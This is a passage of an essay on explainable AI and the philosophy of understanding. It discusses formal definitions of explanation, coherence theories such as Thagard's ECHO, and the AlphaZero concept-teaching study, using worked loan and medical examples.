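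### Knowing that and knowing how

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, divide understanding differently. They distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. They call the first "comprehension", which in their use covers all knowledge a person can put into words and so goes well beyond grasping what an explanation says. Their word for knowing how is "enabledness". Each can be shallow or deep, which gives four fields:

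| | Little practical ability | Much practical ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Little knowledge** | A beginner who can form a few English sentences with "is walking" | A native speaker who always picks the right tense and cannot say why |
| **Much knowledge** | A learner who knows the rules of English tenses but cannot use them in conversation | A scholar who speaks well and can give reasons for each choice |

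Buschmeier and colleagues suggest different tests for different combinations of knowledge and practical ability. Asking for a summary is enough to detect shallow knowledge. To find out how deep a practical ability goes, a researcher can set tasks like the ones in the explanation and then change them. Someone who solves the tasks but cannot say how probably has ability without much knowledge. For people who seem to have both, the best test is an unfamiliar problem that they can solve only by using what they know flexibly. Someone with much knowledge but little ability should answer questions about the rules well but do poorly in practice.

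Buschmeier and colleagues also construct a hypothetical loan scenario. The client knows how to read counterfactual explanations but knows little about how banks decide. From the application form, she gathers which facts the decision probably depends on. After a refusal, she asks about her income and the loan's size, length and purpose. She finds that the inputs are interdependent and that several small changes may work better than one large change. By trying further changes, she learns to predict decisions, and eventually she can choose which loan to apply for. Her knowledge and practical ability help each other grow. The scenario depends on the client asking good questions without help, which Buschmeier and colleagues regard as a weakness of current explanation systems.

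The man in the Chinese Room would be an extreme case of someone with little knowledge and much ability. Buschmeier and colleagues doubt that such people exist, because using a skill flexibly in new situations takes some knowledge of what one is doing. If they are right, a user who can handle a wide range of new cases almost certainly knows something about the system, even if she cannot say what.

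### The feeling of understanding

People can feel that they understand something when they do not. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel was wary of the notion of understanding because a poor explanation can remove someone's puzzlement as well as a good one can. Conspiracy theories do this for many people. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

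The best-known evidence in psychology is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. They asked people to judge how well they understood everyday objects, then compared those judgments with the explanations people could actually give. People systematically overestimated their understanding. Keil's later examples, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are how a helicopter achieves lift and how pedalling moves a bicycle forward. Many people believe they could explain these until they try and notice what they do not know. Sokol and Flach suggest testing explainees in a similar way, by having the system question them after it has explained a decision.

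Readable models can mislead people too. Sokol and Flach cite a 2022 finding by Bell and colleagues that people without technical training who are shown a diagram of a decision tree assume that the feature at the top is the most important. Suppose a bank's tree first checks whether the applicant is already a customer, then approves customers who owe less than €12,000 and non-customers who owe less than €10,000. Being a customer comes first in the diagram, but it changes the decision only for people who owe between €10,000 and €12,000, and debt alone decides the other cases. A reader could follow every branch correctly, feel that she understood the tree and still wrongly conclude that being a customer matters most.

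Confidence is sometimes justified. Páez describes a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which 51 graduate business students solved credit-scoring problems using different kinds of simple model. The students were faster, more accurate and more confident in their answers with decision tables than with trees or rules. Páez thinks the study is of limited use because the models were extremely simple and the participants so alike. It does suggest that a format can improve both performance and confidence, but a questionnaire that measures only confidence cannot show whether performance has improved too.

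Buschmeier and colleagues expect people to misjudge what they know more often than what they can do, presumably because a failed attempt is hard to overlook. They recommend giving more weight to a correct action, or to a follow-up question that only someone who had understood would ask, than to a nod or a satisfied survey answer. A company explaining its own decision to an unhappy customer has less reason to check for understanding this carefully, since a satisfied customer is less likely to complain.

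Philosophers in Hempel's day often tied the sense of understanding to a feeling of familiarity, and an explanation that agrees with what someone already believes is likely to feel familiar. An applicant who already suspected that her debts were the problem may be content to hear that they were too high, but she still does not know whether paying off €3,000 would be enough to change the decision.

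## Knowledge gaps and background knowledge

An applicant who already suspected that her debts were the problem learns very little from hearing that they were too high. Several formal accounts of explanation therefore require an explanation to fill a knowledge gap, which is the information a person lacks when they ask why something happened.

The facts an explanation needs to supply depend on what the person already knows. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* repeats Gärdenfors's example of Mr. Johansson, who has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. A close friend knows about the job but perhaps not the danger, so the friend needs to hear that 70% of people who work with asbestos develop lung cancer (a figure made up for the example, not a medical estimate). A doctor who has never met Mr. Johansson needs to hear about his job, and someone who knows neither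 fact needs both. A loan applicant is usually in the friend's position because she knows her own income and debts but not how the model uses them.

### Explaining an event by making it less surprising

Gärdenfors published his definition in *Knowledge in Flux* (1988). It starts from the explainee's beliefs K, which consist of the situations she considers possible and a probability for each. P stands for her present probabilities, and P⁻ for those in the reduced beliefs, which leave out her knowledge that the event X happened. A statement E explains X to her if

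P⁻(X | E) > P⁻(X) and P(E) < 1.

The left inequality means that E makes the event less surprising. The right inequality represents the knowledge gap by requiring that she is not already certain of E. It uses her present beliefs, so it also rules out as an explanation anything she has already inferred with certainty from the event itself.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan if the credit register lists an unpaid bill or the employer has not confirmed the applicant's income, and for no other reason. Before hearing from the bank, the applicant thinks there is a 10% chance that the register lists an unpaid bill and a 20% chance that her income is unconfirmed, and she treats the two as independent.

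| Situation | Before she learns of the refusal | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 72% | 0% |
| Unpaid bill only | 8% | 29% |
| Unconfirmed income only | 18% | 64% |
| Both problems | 2% | 7% |

In her reduced beliefs, the probability of a refusal is 8 + 18 + 2 = 28%. An unpaid bill would raise it to 100%. Even after the refusal, she is not certain that there is an unpaid bill, since its probability is only 10/28, or about 36%. The unpaid bill therefore meets both conditions.

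Unconfirmed income does equally well, although it is twice as likely, at 71%. Gärdenfors measures the power of an explanation by how much it raises the probability of the event, and ignores how probable the explanation itself is. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* objects that when a common disease and a rare one would explain a symptom equally well, the common one is the better explanation. But it adds that rarity no longer matters once a trusted expert has named the disease. A bank that reports its actual reason is like that expert, so the applicant need not prefer the explanation she previously thought more likely.

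The definition is also too broad. "The bank refused the loan and a coin landed heads" makes the refusal certain, and the applicant does not know how the coin landed, so the statement counts as an explanation with the greatest possible power. Correlations also count as explanations. If 90% of refused applicants and 5% of successful ones receive a thin envelope, then receiving one raises the probability of a refusal from 28% to 87.5%, but the envelope is not why the bank refused. Gärdenfors would call it an explanation, though not a causal one.

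### Causes that the explainee considers possible

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define explanation in terms of causes instead. They describe the world with variables and with equations that fix how some variables depend on others. In the example, one equation makes the bank refuse whenever at least one of the two problems is present. K is now the set of situations that the explainee considers possible. The applicant knows about the refusal, so three of the four situations in the table remain. In this framework, E explains X if:

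- X is true in every situation in K;
- in every situation in K where E is true, E is sufficient to cause X;
- E contains nothing superfluous;
- E is false in at least one situation in K and true in at least one.

The unpaid bill passes because it is true in two of the three situations and causes the refusal in both. When both problems are present, the application would have been refused even without the unpaid bill, but Halpern and Pearl still count the bill as a cause because the outcome would have depended on it if the employer had confirmed the income. The thin envelope fails because it causes nothing, and the coin fails because it is unnecessary.

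One half of the last condition on the list requires that E is false in some situation, which ensures that the applicant does not already know it. This rules out "there was oxygen in the atmosphere" as an explanation of the Challenger explosion for anyone who takes oxygen for granted. It also means that some events need no explanation. If the applicant has checked the register and found no unpaid bill, only one situation is left, and she can work out that her employer did not confirm her income.

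The other half, that E is true in some situation in K, is a consistency condition. It requires that E can be true together with everything the explainee believes. Halpern and Pearl justify it on logical grounds, since without it an explanation could pass vacuously. Suppose the applicant is certain she has no twin, and someone suggests that the bank confused her with her twin. K contains no situation in which this is true, so the claim that it causes the refusal in every such situation holds trivially. Without the condition, claims she had ruled out could explain anything. This reason for the condition does not depend on what people accept or what helps them understand.

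How much the condition excludes depends on whether K contains knowledge or mere belief. Halpern and Pearl say they largely blur this distinction. If K contains only knowledge, the actual situation is always in it, and every true explanation is consistent with K. The condition can exclude a true explanation only if the explainee has a false belief, for example if the applicant is wrongly certain that the register lists no unpaid bill. Halpern and Pearl also attribute the condition to Gärdenfors and write his requirement as 0 < P(E) < 1, but the earlier restatement in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* has only P(E) < 1.

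Halpern later kept the consistency condition as a strict requirement but no longer required a knowledge gap. Under the definition in his 2016 book, which *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) uses, the explainee must still consider an explanation possible, but it can be a fact she already knows, in which case it is called "trivial". This fits ordinary speech better, since people say "that explains it" about facts they have just learned.

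Mathematical facts are true in every possible situation, so on the original definition everyone already knows them and nobody could learn anything from a mathematical explanation. For example, 4373 is the sum of two squares, 62² + 23², because it is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and by Fermat's two-squares theorem every such prime is a sum of two squares. To allow people to learn from such explanations, Halpern lets K include mathematically impossible situations that the person has not been able to rule out. The definition needs the same change to cover an engineer who has every parameter of a neural network. The output follows from the parameters and the input by arithmetic, so in principle she has all the facts, but she may still have no idea why the network refused an applicant.

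### Questions that start from a surprise

Gärdenfors holds that people seek explanations for things they know but did not expect. In his account, an explanation relieves the "cognitive dissonance" between the event and the person's other beliefs. Sokol and Flach similarly observe that interest in explanations of AI usually arises when a system fails, behaves oddly or conflicts with what the explainee believes or expects, although people also ask in order to learn or to complete a task.

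This makes it harder to demand that explanations agree with prior beliefs, since people often ask for an explanation because those beliefs led them to expect something else. Whether an explanation can still agree with them depends on how strong the expectation was. In the worked example, the applicant thought a refusal unlikely but possible, so learning about the unpaid bill removes her surprise without contradicting anything she believed. But suppose she was certain that the bank approves everyone who earns more than €50,000, and she earns €55,000. The refusal then shows that at least one of her beliefs is false, so no explanation can agree with them all. An explanation that did not address the €50,000 rule would leave her expecting approval next time.

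The doctors in the pneumonia project had the milder kind of surprise. They did not expect asthma patients to die less often, but they explained it by prompt and intensive treatment, drawing on what they already knew about hospitals.

### What the explainee has to know already

In both formal definitions, beliefs determine what an explanation can add. The explainee also needs some of them in order to make use of it. Sokol and Flach put this second role at the centre of their definition, which they summarize as

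Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Background Knowledge).

This equation is a summary and can't be used for calculation. Transparency stands for information about how the system works, and the vertical bar means "given". Understanding is the result of reasoning from that information, using what the explainee already knows. Either the explainee or the explaining system can do the reasoning.

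Sokol and Flach illustrate the formula with decision trees. Someone who knows how to follow the branches (knowledge about machine learning) and what the features mean (knowledge about the subject) can understand a small tree from a diagram. A tree three questions deep has at most 8 endpoints, while one fifteen questions deep can have 32,768. The larger diagram is just as transparent, but few people can reason about it, so Sokol and Flach use an algorithm to do this. For a refused applicant, the algorithm could look for a neighbouring endpoint that leads to approval and differs only in the answer to the last question. She then needs to be told only that question, for example whether she owes less than €10,000.

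People can also misread a small decision tree if they lack the right background knowledge. In the 2022 finding that Sokol and Flach cite, lay readers took the feature at the top for the most important one. They could read every word in the diagram but did not know how to interpret a feature's position. They seem to have relied on a different rule, perhaps from lists that put the most important item first.

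Sokol and Flach add that the formula assumes the explainee's background knowledge "aligns" with the way the system presents its information. This alignment requires shared concepts rather than agreement, since their remedy for poor alignment is to express the information in concepts the explainee can grasp. A loan officer who can read the bank's tree can reason from it while disagreeing with half its rules.

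### Missing concepts and contrary beliefs

An explanation can fail because the user lacks a concept or because she believes something that contradicts the explanation. Suppose a bank tells two applicants that it refused them because their credit utilization was too high. One has never heard the term and only needs to be told that it means the share of her credit limit that she is using, and that she has used €4,500 of €5,000, or 90%. The other knows the term but is convinced that heavy use of credit shows experience and raises a score. A definition won't help her because she already understands the bank's claim and thinks it is wrong, so she needs evidence of how the model treats utilization.

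Both applicants might say that the explanation makes no sense, and a survey with only that question would not distinguish between their problems. A designer who then concluded that explanations should agree with prior beliefs might leave out utilization, even though one applicant needed only a definition.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The strongest test of whether people can learn a concept they lack comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. Even so, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found strong correspondences between patterns inside its network and concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025)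 instead looked for concepts that human players do not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a position. To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it rated best with inferior ones and searched for a direction v that satisfied

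v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and the worse continuation. Among the directions that met this condition, the method favoured those with few non-zero entries, in order to leave out irrelevant information.

This produced many candidates, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They used a version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and dropped 27.1% of those concepts because AlphaZero's games did not consistently give the better reconstruction.

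Each of the four grandmasters had won a world championship title. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without any name or description of the concepts. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
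|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it, a rise from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, however, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that the lesson may simply have primed the players to look for stranger moves.

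One puzzle shows what the grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, so that Black would push a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pushed pawn weakens Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total, and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

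Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so the new concept here combined familiar ones in a way that went against a familiar principle. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) suggest that such principles bias players towards certain ideas before they have analysed the position. They describe one grandmaster who failed to learn a concept that involved playing for space while behind in material, and rejected the correct move because a reply seemed to let Black keep the extra material. They also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. These players had seen the idea, and perhaps comprehended it, but did not accept it.

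The study gives modest evidence that people can learn from a system whose ideas conflict with their habits. The conflict was mild, because rules of thumb in chess have exceptions, and a player can learn another without giving up the rule. The grandmasters also had far more background knowledge than almost anyone else. Schut and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, citing the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what is just beyond what they can do unaided. The study included no weaker players for comparison, so it doesn't show how much background knowledge the lesson required.

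### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that understanding AI more generally will require new words. Their premise is that people and machines have different concepts, even where those concepts seem to match. They propose coining a word for a model's concept when people need to talk about it, and teaching models words for human concepts in the same way.

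Hewitt and colleagues' proof of concept uses the second direction more than the first. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. They added new words to a model and trained only the embeddings of those words, using examples of preferred responses. One new word, placed in a prompt, controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own standard of a good response, so that people could use it in prompts and study the responses.

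A new word can also guard against confirmation bias. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Because the word is familiar, people are inclined to assume that the unit responds to what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways not yet understood. On this view, when an explanation in familiar words agrees with what people believe, it may do so only because they read their own meaning into it.

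A critic could object that people can already describe a new concept at length in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but say the descriptions would be too cumbersome to use, as if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. Their case is therefore more about convenience than their title suggests, though convenience matters a lot when people need to combine many concepts in one thought. Another objection is that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite once models surpass people, because people will then lack the concepts behind the models' best work.

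Naming a concept is also much easier than understanding it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Halpern and Pearl show that an explanation can require little more than naming a cause. In their example, a television has sound but no picture, and the owner knows that this sometimes happens even when the picture tube works. The failure may have no explanation in their framework because the causal model has no variable for the other cause. Adding that variable provides an explanation, even if nobody knows anything else about the cause. Halpern and Pearl compare this to how doctors name clusters of symptoms so that the names can serve as explanations. Similarly, "The model refused you because of factor M" would not help an applicant understand the decision until she learned what else M affects and how it relates to things she knows, such as her debts. One grandmaster made sense of an unfamiliar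 AlphaZero queen move in this way, by noting that it stopped an enemy knight from advancing and protected a square that White needed.

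## Coherence as a condition of understanding

Several philosophers think that people understand any fact much as the grandmaster understood AlphaZero's queen move, once it fits among beliefs that support and explain one another. If they are right, even an accurate explanation might not give users understanding if it does not fit their beliefs.

### Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence

Miller took his criterion from a theory that Thagard (1989), in *Explanatory coherence*, offered as an account of how people accept and reject hypotheses, both in science and in everyday life. Miller does not say how such a theory could support a requirement on understanding. The argument would have to run roughly like this:

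1. People accept an explanation only if it coheres with their other beliefs better than its rivals do.
2. To understand something through an explanation, a person has to accept the explanation.
3. So people can understand something only through an explanation that coheres with their other beliefs.

How much this conclusion demands depends on what the theory means by coherence. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives seven principles:

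- Symmetry: If one claim coheres with another, the second coheres equally with the first. The same goes for conflict.
- Explanation: A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these ties are.
- Analogy: Similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere.
- Data priority: A claim that reports an observation has some acceptability of its own.
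- Contradiction: Claims that contradict each other conflict.
- Competition: Two hypotheses that explain the same fact conflict, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together.
- Acceptability: How acceptable a claim is depends on how well it coheres with all the others. A hypothesis loses acceptability if it explains only a little of the relevant evidence.

Hypotheses can compete without contradicting each other. Thagard points out that scientists generally treat a meteorite and a fall in sea level as rival explanations for the extinction of the dinosaurs, even though both could have contributed to it.

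None of the seven principles favours a belief just because the person held it first. In this theory, an old belief may be hard to dislodge because it explains a lot, but a new hypothesis that explains more can replace it.

### The asthma case as a network

Thagard built the principles into a computer program called ECHO. It represents each claim by a unit with an activation, a number between −1 (complete rejection) and 1 (complete acceptance). Units for claims that cohere have a link with a weight of 0.04, and units for claims that conflict have one with a weight of −0.06. A special evidence unit, whose activation is always 1, has a positive link to every observation. All the other units start at 0. In each cycle the program calculates the input to a unit,

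net = Σ (weight of link × activation of the linked unit),

and then changes the unit's activation, a, to

0.95a + net × (1 − a) if net is positive, or
0.95a + net × (a + 1) if it is not.

Each claim's activation fades by 5% per cycle, while positive input pushes it towards 1 and negative input towards −1. The program stops when the activations no longer change. It accepts the claims whose activation ends above zero and rejects those whose activation ends below.

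The smallest useful network for the pneumonia data has one observation, that patients with asthma died less often, and two hypotheses that would explain it. One is that asthma protects against dying of pneumonia, and the other is that asthma patients get more care. The observation has an activation of 0.04 after the first cycle, and each hypothesis has an activation of 0.0016 after the second. Because the two hypotheses receive identical inputs, their activations rise together and both settle at 0.17.

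A doctor would bring in her belief that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. This belief explains why hospitals give such patients more care and why, as she has observed herself, they often struggle to breathe. It also contradicts the hypothesis that asthma protects. With these links in place, the hypothesis of more care is slightly ahead by the third cycle, at 0.0045 against 0.0044, and the gap then widens until ECHO rejects the hypothesis that asthma protects.

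Now suppose we learn that asthma patients also died less often when they stayed at home, and when they waited as long as everyone else for a bed. More care explains neither finding, but a protective effect of asthma would explain both.

| Claim | Without the doctor's belief | With it | With two new findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma patients died less often (observation) | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
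| They often struggle to breathe (observation) | – | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Asthma protects | 0.17 | −0.52 | 0.71 |
| Asthma patients get more care | 0.17 | 0.60 | −0.46 |
| Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous | – | 0.61 | −0.50 |

In the middle column, the doctor's prior belief determines which hypothesis ECHO accepts. In the last column, ECHO rejects that belief, although it is the oldest in the network.

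Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, describe a way to check such results by adding up the weights of satisfied links. A positive link is satisfied if a person accepts both claims or rejects both, and a negative link is satisfied if she accepts one and rejects the other. The most coherent set of beliefs has the greatest total. Before the new findings, rejecting only "asthma protects" gives a total of 0.32 out of 0.36, while keeping it and rejecting the other two hypotheses gives 0.28. With one new finding, the two sets tie at 0.36. With both findings, the set that keeps the protective hypothesis has the higher total, 0.44 to 0.40.

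Five claims allow only 32 combinations of acceptance and rejection, but 100 claims allow about 10³⁰. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always find the best combination. ECHO finds good combinations but does not guarantee the best one, and no network they tried needed more than 200 cycles.

The result also depends on how someone divides the evidence into claims. If someone entered the doctor's experience into the network as three observations instead of one, her belief would win again, by 0.56 to 0.52. ECHO shows what follows from a given set of links, but a person who wants a particular answer can often choose claims and links that produce it.

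### Accepting a claim and understanding it

In 1993, Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested the theory on people in the experiment about Cheryl's symptoms that Miller describes. They compared pregnancy with the combination of three causes, and also showed some participants only one of those causes: that Cheryl had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis, or had a stomach virus. Participants rated how good and how probable the explanations were. As the theory predicts, they preferred explanations that covered more symptoms and needed fewer causes. In ECHO, the unit for pregnancy would receive activation from all three symptoms, while the unit for each of the other causes would receive it from only one.

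Thagard and Verbeurgt report that tests of this kind have found strong correlations between people's confidence in an explanation and the activation of the corresponding unit. This is good evidence for a theory of acceptance. But participants can rate an explanation of Cheryl's nausea without being able to use it in other ways, such as saying which symptoms would remain if she turned out not to be pregnant. The ratings therefore do not show how well they understood her condition.

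ECHO also leaves out the part of the process that looks most like understanding, which is recognizing which claims explain which. A person has to enter those relations, and the program then computes which claims to accept. In the pneumonia project, the doctors realized that prompt treatment could explain a low death rate, but a user of ECHO would have to supply that insight as an input.

Thagard and Verbeurgt do extend the theory well beyond acceptance. One of the dozen or so coherence problems they list results in understanding, when readers choose between the meanings of ambiguous words. "The pen is in the bank" might be about a writing tool and a financial institution, or about an animal enclosure and the side of a river, and readers choose the meanings that fit each other and the context. But this kind of understanding is only comprehension, and the doctors already comprehended the asthma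 rule.

The second premise of the argument is that people must accept an explanation to understand something through it. This is plausible if the claim they must accept is about how the decision was made. An applicant who thinks the bank is lying about its reasons will not come to understand the refusal by hearing them. But a doctor only has to accept that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk. In a network of her beliefs, this claim would have a positive link to the low scores it explains and no negative link to her belief that asthma is dangerous.

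The argument therefore supports a weaker requirement than the one XAI researchers draw from the theory, because its conclusion concerns the beliefs a person ends up with rather than those she started with.

### Understanding as a grasp of connections

Some epistemologists connect coherence to understanding directly, without going through acceptance. For Kvanvig, understanding requires "the grasping of explanatory and other coherence-making relationships" in a large body of information. The philosopher Catherine Elgin likewise writes of a "suitably unified, integrated, coherent body of information". Khalifa, in *Must Understanding Be Coherent?*, quotes both but says he has found no explicit argument for their position, so he supplies one, which he calls the Connection Argument:

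1. Other things being equal, the more connections a person grasps between a fact and other relevant claims, the better she understands why the fact is so.
2. The best explanation of this is that understanding improves as a person's beliefs become more coherent.
3. So, probably, understanding does improve in this way.

The first premise is hard to deny. In *Can Probabilistic Coherence be a Measure of Understanding?*, Gijsbers (2015) supports it with the philosopher Peter Kosso's example of an imaginary being that knows every particular fact about the universe but understands nothing, because it sees no connection between any two of them.

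Khalifa accepts the first premise and attacks the second. He measures understanding against the ideal of scientific knowledge of an explanation. Scientists typically consider the plausible explanations of a fact, compare them using evidence, and then believe the best-supported one, reject the clearly weaker ones and stay undecided about the rest. The resulting belief must also be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Anyone who follows this process will grasp many connections, because comparing two hypotheses means finding evidence that one of them explains and the other does not. The connected beliefs that Kvanvig and Elgin emphasize would then be a by-product of testing explanations.

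He also argues that his account does better where the two disagree. Andy asks a large number of independent experts what causes stomach ulcers. They all say bacteria, but none mentions any evidence. Betty asks no one. She considers the possible explanations, studies a smaller number of experiments and reaches the same conclusion. Khalifa stipulates that Andy's beliefs are far more coherent, because so many testimonies support one another, but Betty clearly understands ulcers better. In a variant, Charlie's advisers are frauds who all happen to invent the same experiment. His beliefs may be even more coherent than Andy's, but his understanding is no better.

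A coherentist can answer that Andy has the wrong kind of coherence. Kvanvig emphasizes explanatory relationships, and Andy has only one about ulcers, because his thousand experts all repeat the same sentence, while Betty has many. Khalifa considers the reply that Betty draws on more background knowledge, and answers that we can always add more experts. That answer works only if every testimony counts towards the kind of coherence that matters.

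His more general answer is a dilemma. If a coherence requirement is already part of how scientists compare explanations, it adds nothing to his account, and if it is not, it does not improve understanding. To illustrate the second possibility, he imagines Eberhard, who knows exactly what Betty knows about ulcers and also speaks German. Eberhard can draw extra inferences from English sentences to German ones, so his beliefs have more connections, but he understands ulcers no better. The example works against theories that count every inference. If a theory counts only explanatory connections, the dilemma shows at most that the two sides describe the same thing in different words.

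For users of AI systems, this disagreement matters less than what the two sides agree on. Both say that a person who understands has connected the explanation with her other beliefs, and neither says that she must have held those beliefs beforehand.

### How bacteria came to explain ulcers

In ulcer research, the correct explanation contradicted what the experts believed. In the 1970s, medical scientists thought that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Antacids relieved the symptoms, which fitted this view, although they did not cure the disease. Scientists also believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in.

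Two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, found bacteria in stomach samples from patients with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and proposed that the bacteria were the cause. Khalifa describes how their 1984 study tried to rule out other explanations. They asked patients about travel, diet, teeth, drugs and contact with animals. A second pathologist examined samples from the last 40 cases without knowing the first one's findings, and in 36 cases the two agreed on whether the patient had gastritis. The bacteria were also far more common in patients with ulcers than chance would explain (p = 0.0002).

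They also answered the objection about acid. The bacteria burrow beneath the stomach's mucus lining and produce enzymes that neutralize the acid around them. Researchers later grew the bacteria in the laboratory and found that ulcers healed more often and returned less often in patients who had got rid of the infection.

A scientist in 1983 who rejected any explanation that contradicted her beliefs would have rejected the bacterial explanation. Coherentists can still cite the case in their favour, and Thagard himself analysed it as one in which scientists came to accept the more coherent theory. By 1995 the bacterial explanation had many more links to the evidence than the acid explanation. Both accounts of understanding therefore fit the outcome. The case counts only against the demand for agreement with prior beliefs, since the coherence came after scientists had given up one of those beliefs.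 The answer about acid probably helped them give it up by showing where it was wrong.

To find out whether the ulcer researchers cared about coherence, Khalifa searched the 27 scientific publications that Thagard had cited. Words beginning with "cohere" never occurred. "Simple" and related words occurred 14 times, but they described things like treatments that patients could follow easily, never explanations. "Test" and related words occurred 217 times. This is weak evidence because, as Khalifa concedes, scientists can prefer coherent theories without using the word. He did find 22 uses of phrases such as "consistent with" in 11 of the publications, often about earlier studies, and takes this as a sign that agreement with what scientists already accept plays some role in their work.

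### Coherence has no direction

An unpaid bill can explain why a bank refused a loan, but the refusal does not explain the unpaid bill. Coherence runs equally in both directions, as the first of Thagard's principles states. Gijsbers shows what trouble this causes for anyone who wants to measure understanding by coherence. One measure he tries, from the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji, compares the probability that a set of claims are all true with what it would be if they were independent:

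C(A₁, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) / [P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ)].

A coherence value of 1 is neutral, and a higher value means that the claims support one another. On this proposal, a person understands a fact if adding it to her other beliefs makes her beliefs more coherent.

The applicant thought there was a 10% chance of an unpaid bill on the register and a 28% chance of a refusal, and she is certain that the bank refuses everyone with an unpaid bill. The rule and the bill together have a coherence of 0.10/0.10 = 1. Adding the refusal raises this to 0.10/(0.10 × 0.28), or about 3.6, so the measure correctly implies that she understands why the bank refused her. But starting with the rule and the refusal and then adding the bill also raises the coherence from 1 to 3.6. By this measure, she understands equally well why she has an unpaid bill, even if she has no idea how it got on the register.

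Coherentists could reply that understanding does run both ways to some extent, since learning about an effect sometimes helps us understand its cause. Gijsbers allows this, but the applicant still understands the refusal much better than the bill, and the measure gives both the same value. Coherentists could also reply that ECHO stores each explanation with a direction, so Thagard's theory keeps this information. But again, the direction comes from whoever enters the explanations.

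The best reply is that coherence is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. A coherentist can then add something else to supply the direction. According to Gijsbers, the resulting theory would have to, among other things, favour causes over effects and count connections that come from general principles but not those that come from accidental patterns. For example, knowing that everyone in a room has a beard does not help anyone understand why Victor, who is in the room, has one. Gijsbers notes that a rival theory by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert already does all this. On their theory, people understand more when they can derive many facts from few basic assumptions.

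The coherence measure also doesn't distinguish true prior beliefs from false ones. Suppose the applicant is wrongly convinced that the bank refuses everyone who applies on a Tuesday, and she assigns the same 10% probability to having applied on a Tuesday as to the unpaid bill. The calculation is the same, so the result is again 3.6. Her beliefs fit together well, but she does not understand the refusal. A coherentist needs a further condition that ties the beliefs to the facts, and Gijsbers mentions that Elgin has discussed such conditions.

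Gijsbers still gives coherence a role. It can account for how a second, quite different explanation of a fact adds to a person's understanding, and how people might understand basic principles that they cannot derive from anything else. He suggests that coherence and derivation from few assumptions each capture part of what people mean by understanding.

### Agreement as a condition of interpretation

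The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can interpret another person without agreeing with her about most things. A listener who hears an unfamiliar language might notice that a speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, and conclude that it means "it is raining". This conclusion assumes that she is usually right about the weather. If she were as likely to be wrong as right, the sentence could mean almost anything. The listener has to work out her beliefs and her meanings at the same time, and he can only begin by assuming that most of her beliefs are true, which for him means that they agree with his own.

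Someone could turn this into an argument about explanations:

1. To understand anything through an explanation, a person has to know what the explanation means.
2. She can know what it means only if she agrees with its source about most things.
3. So she can understand only through explanations from sources with which she mostly agrees.

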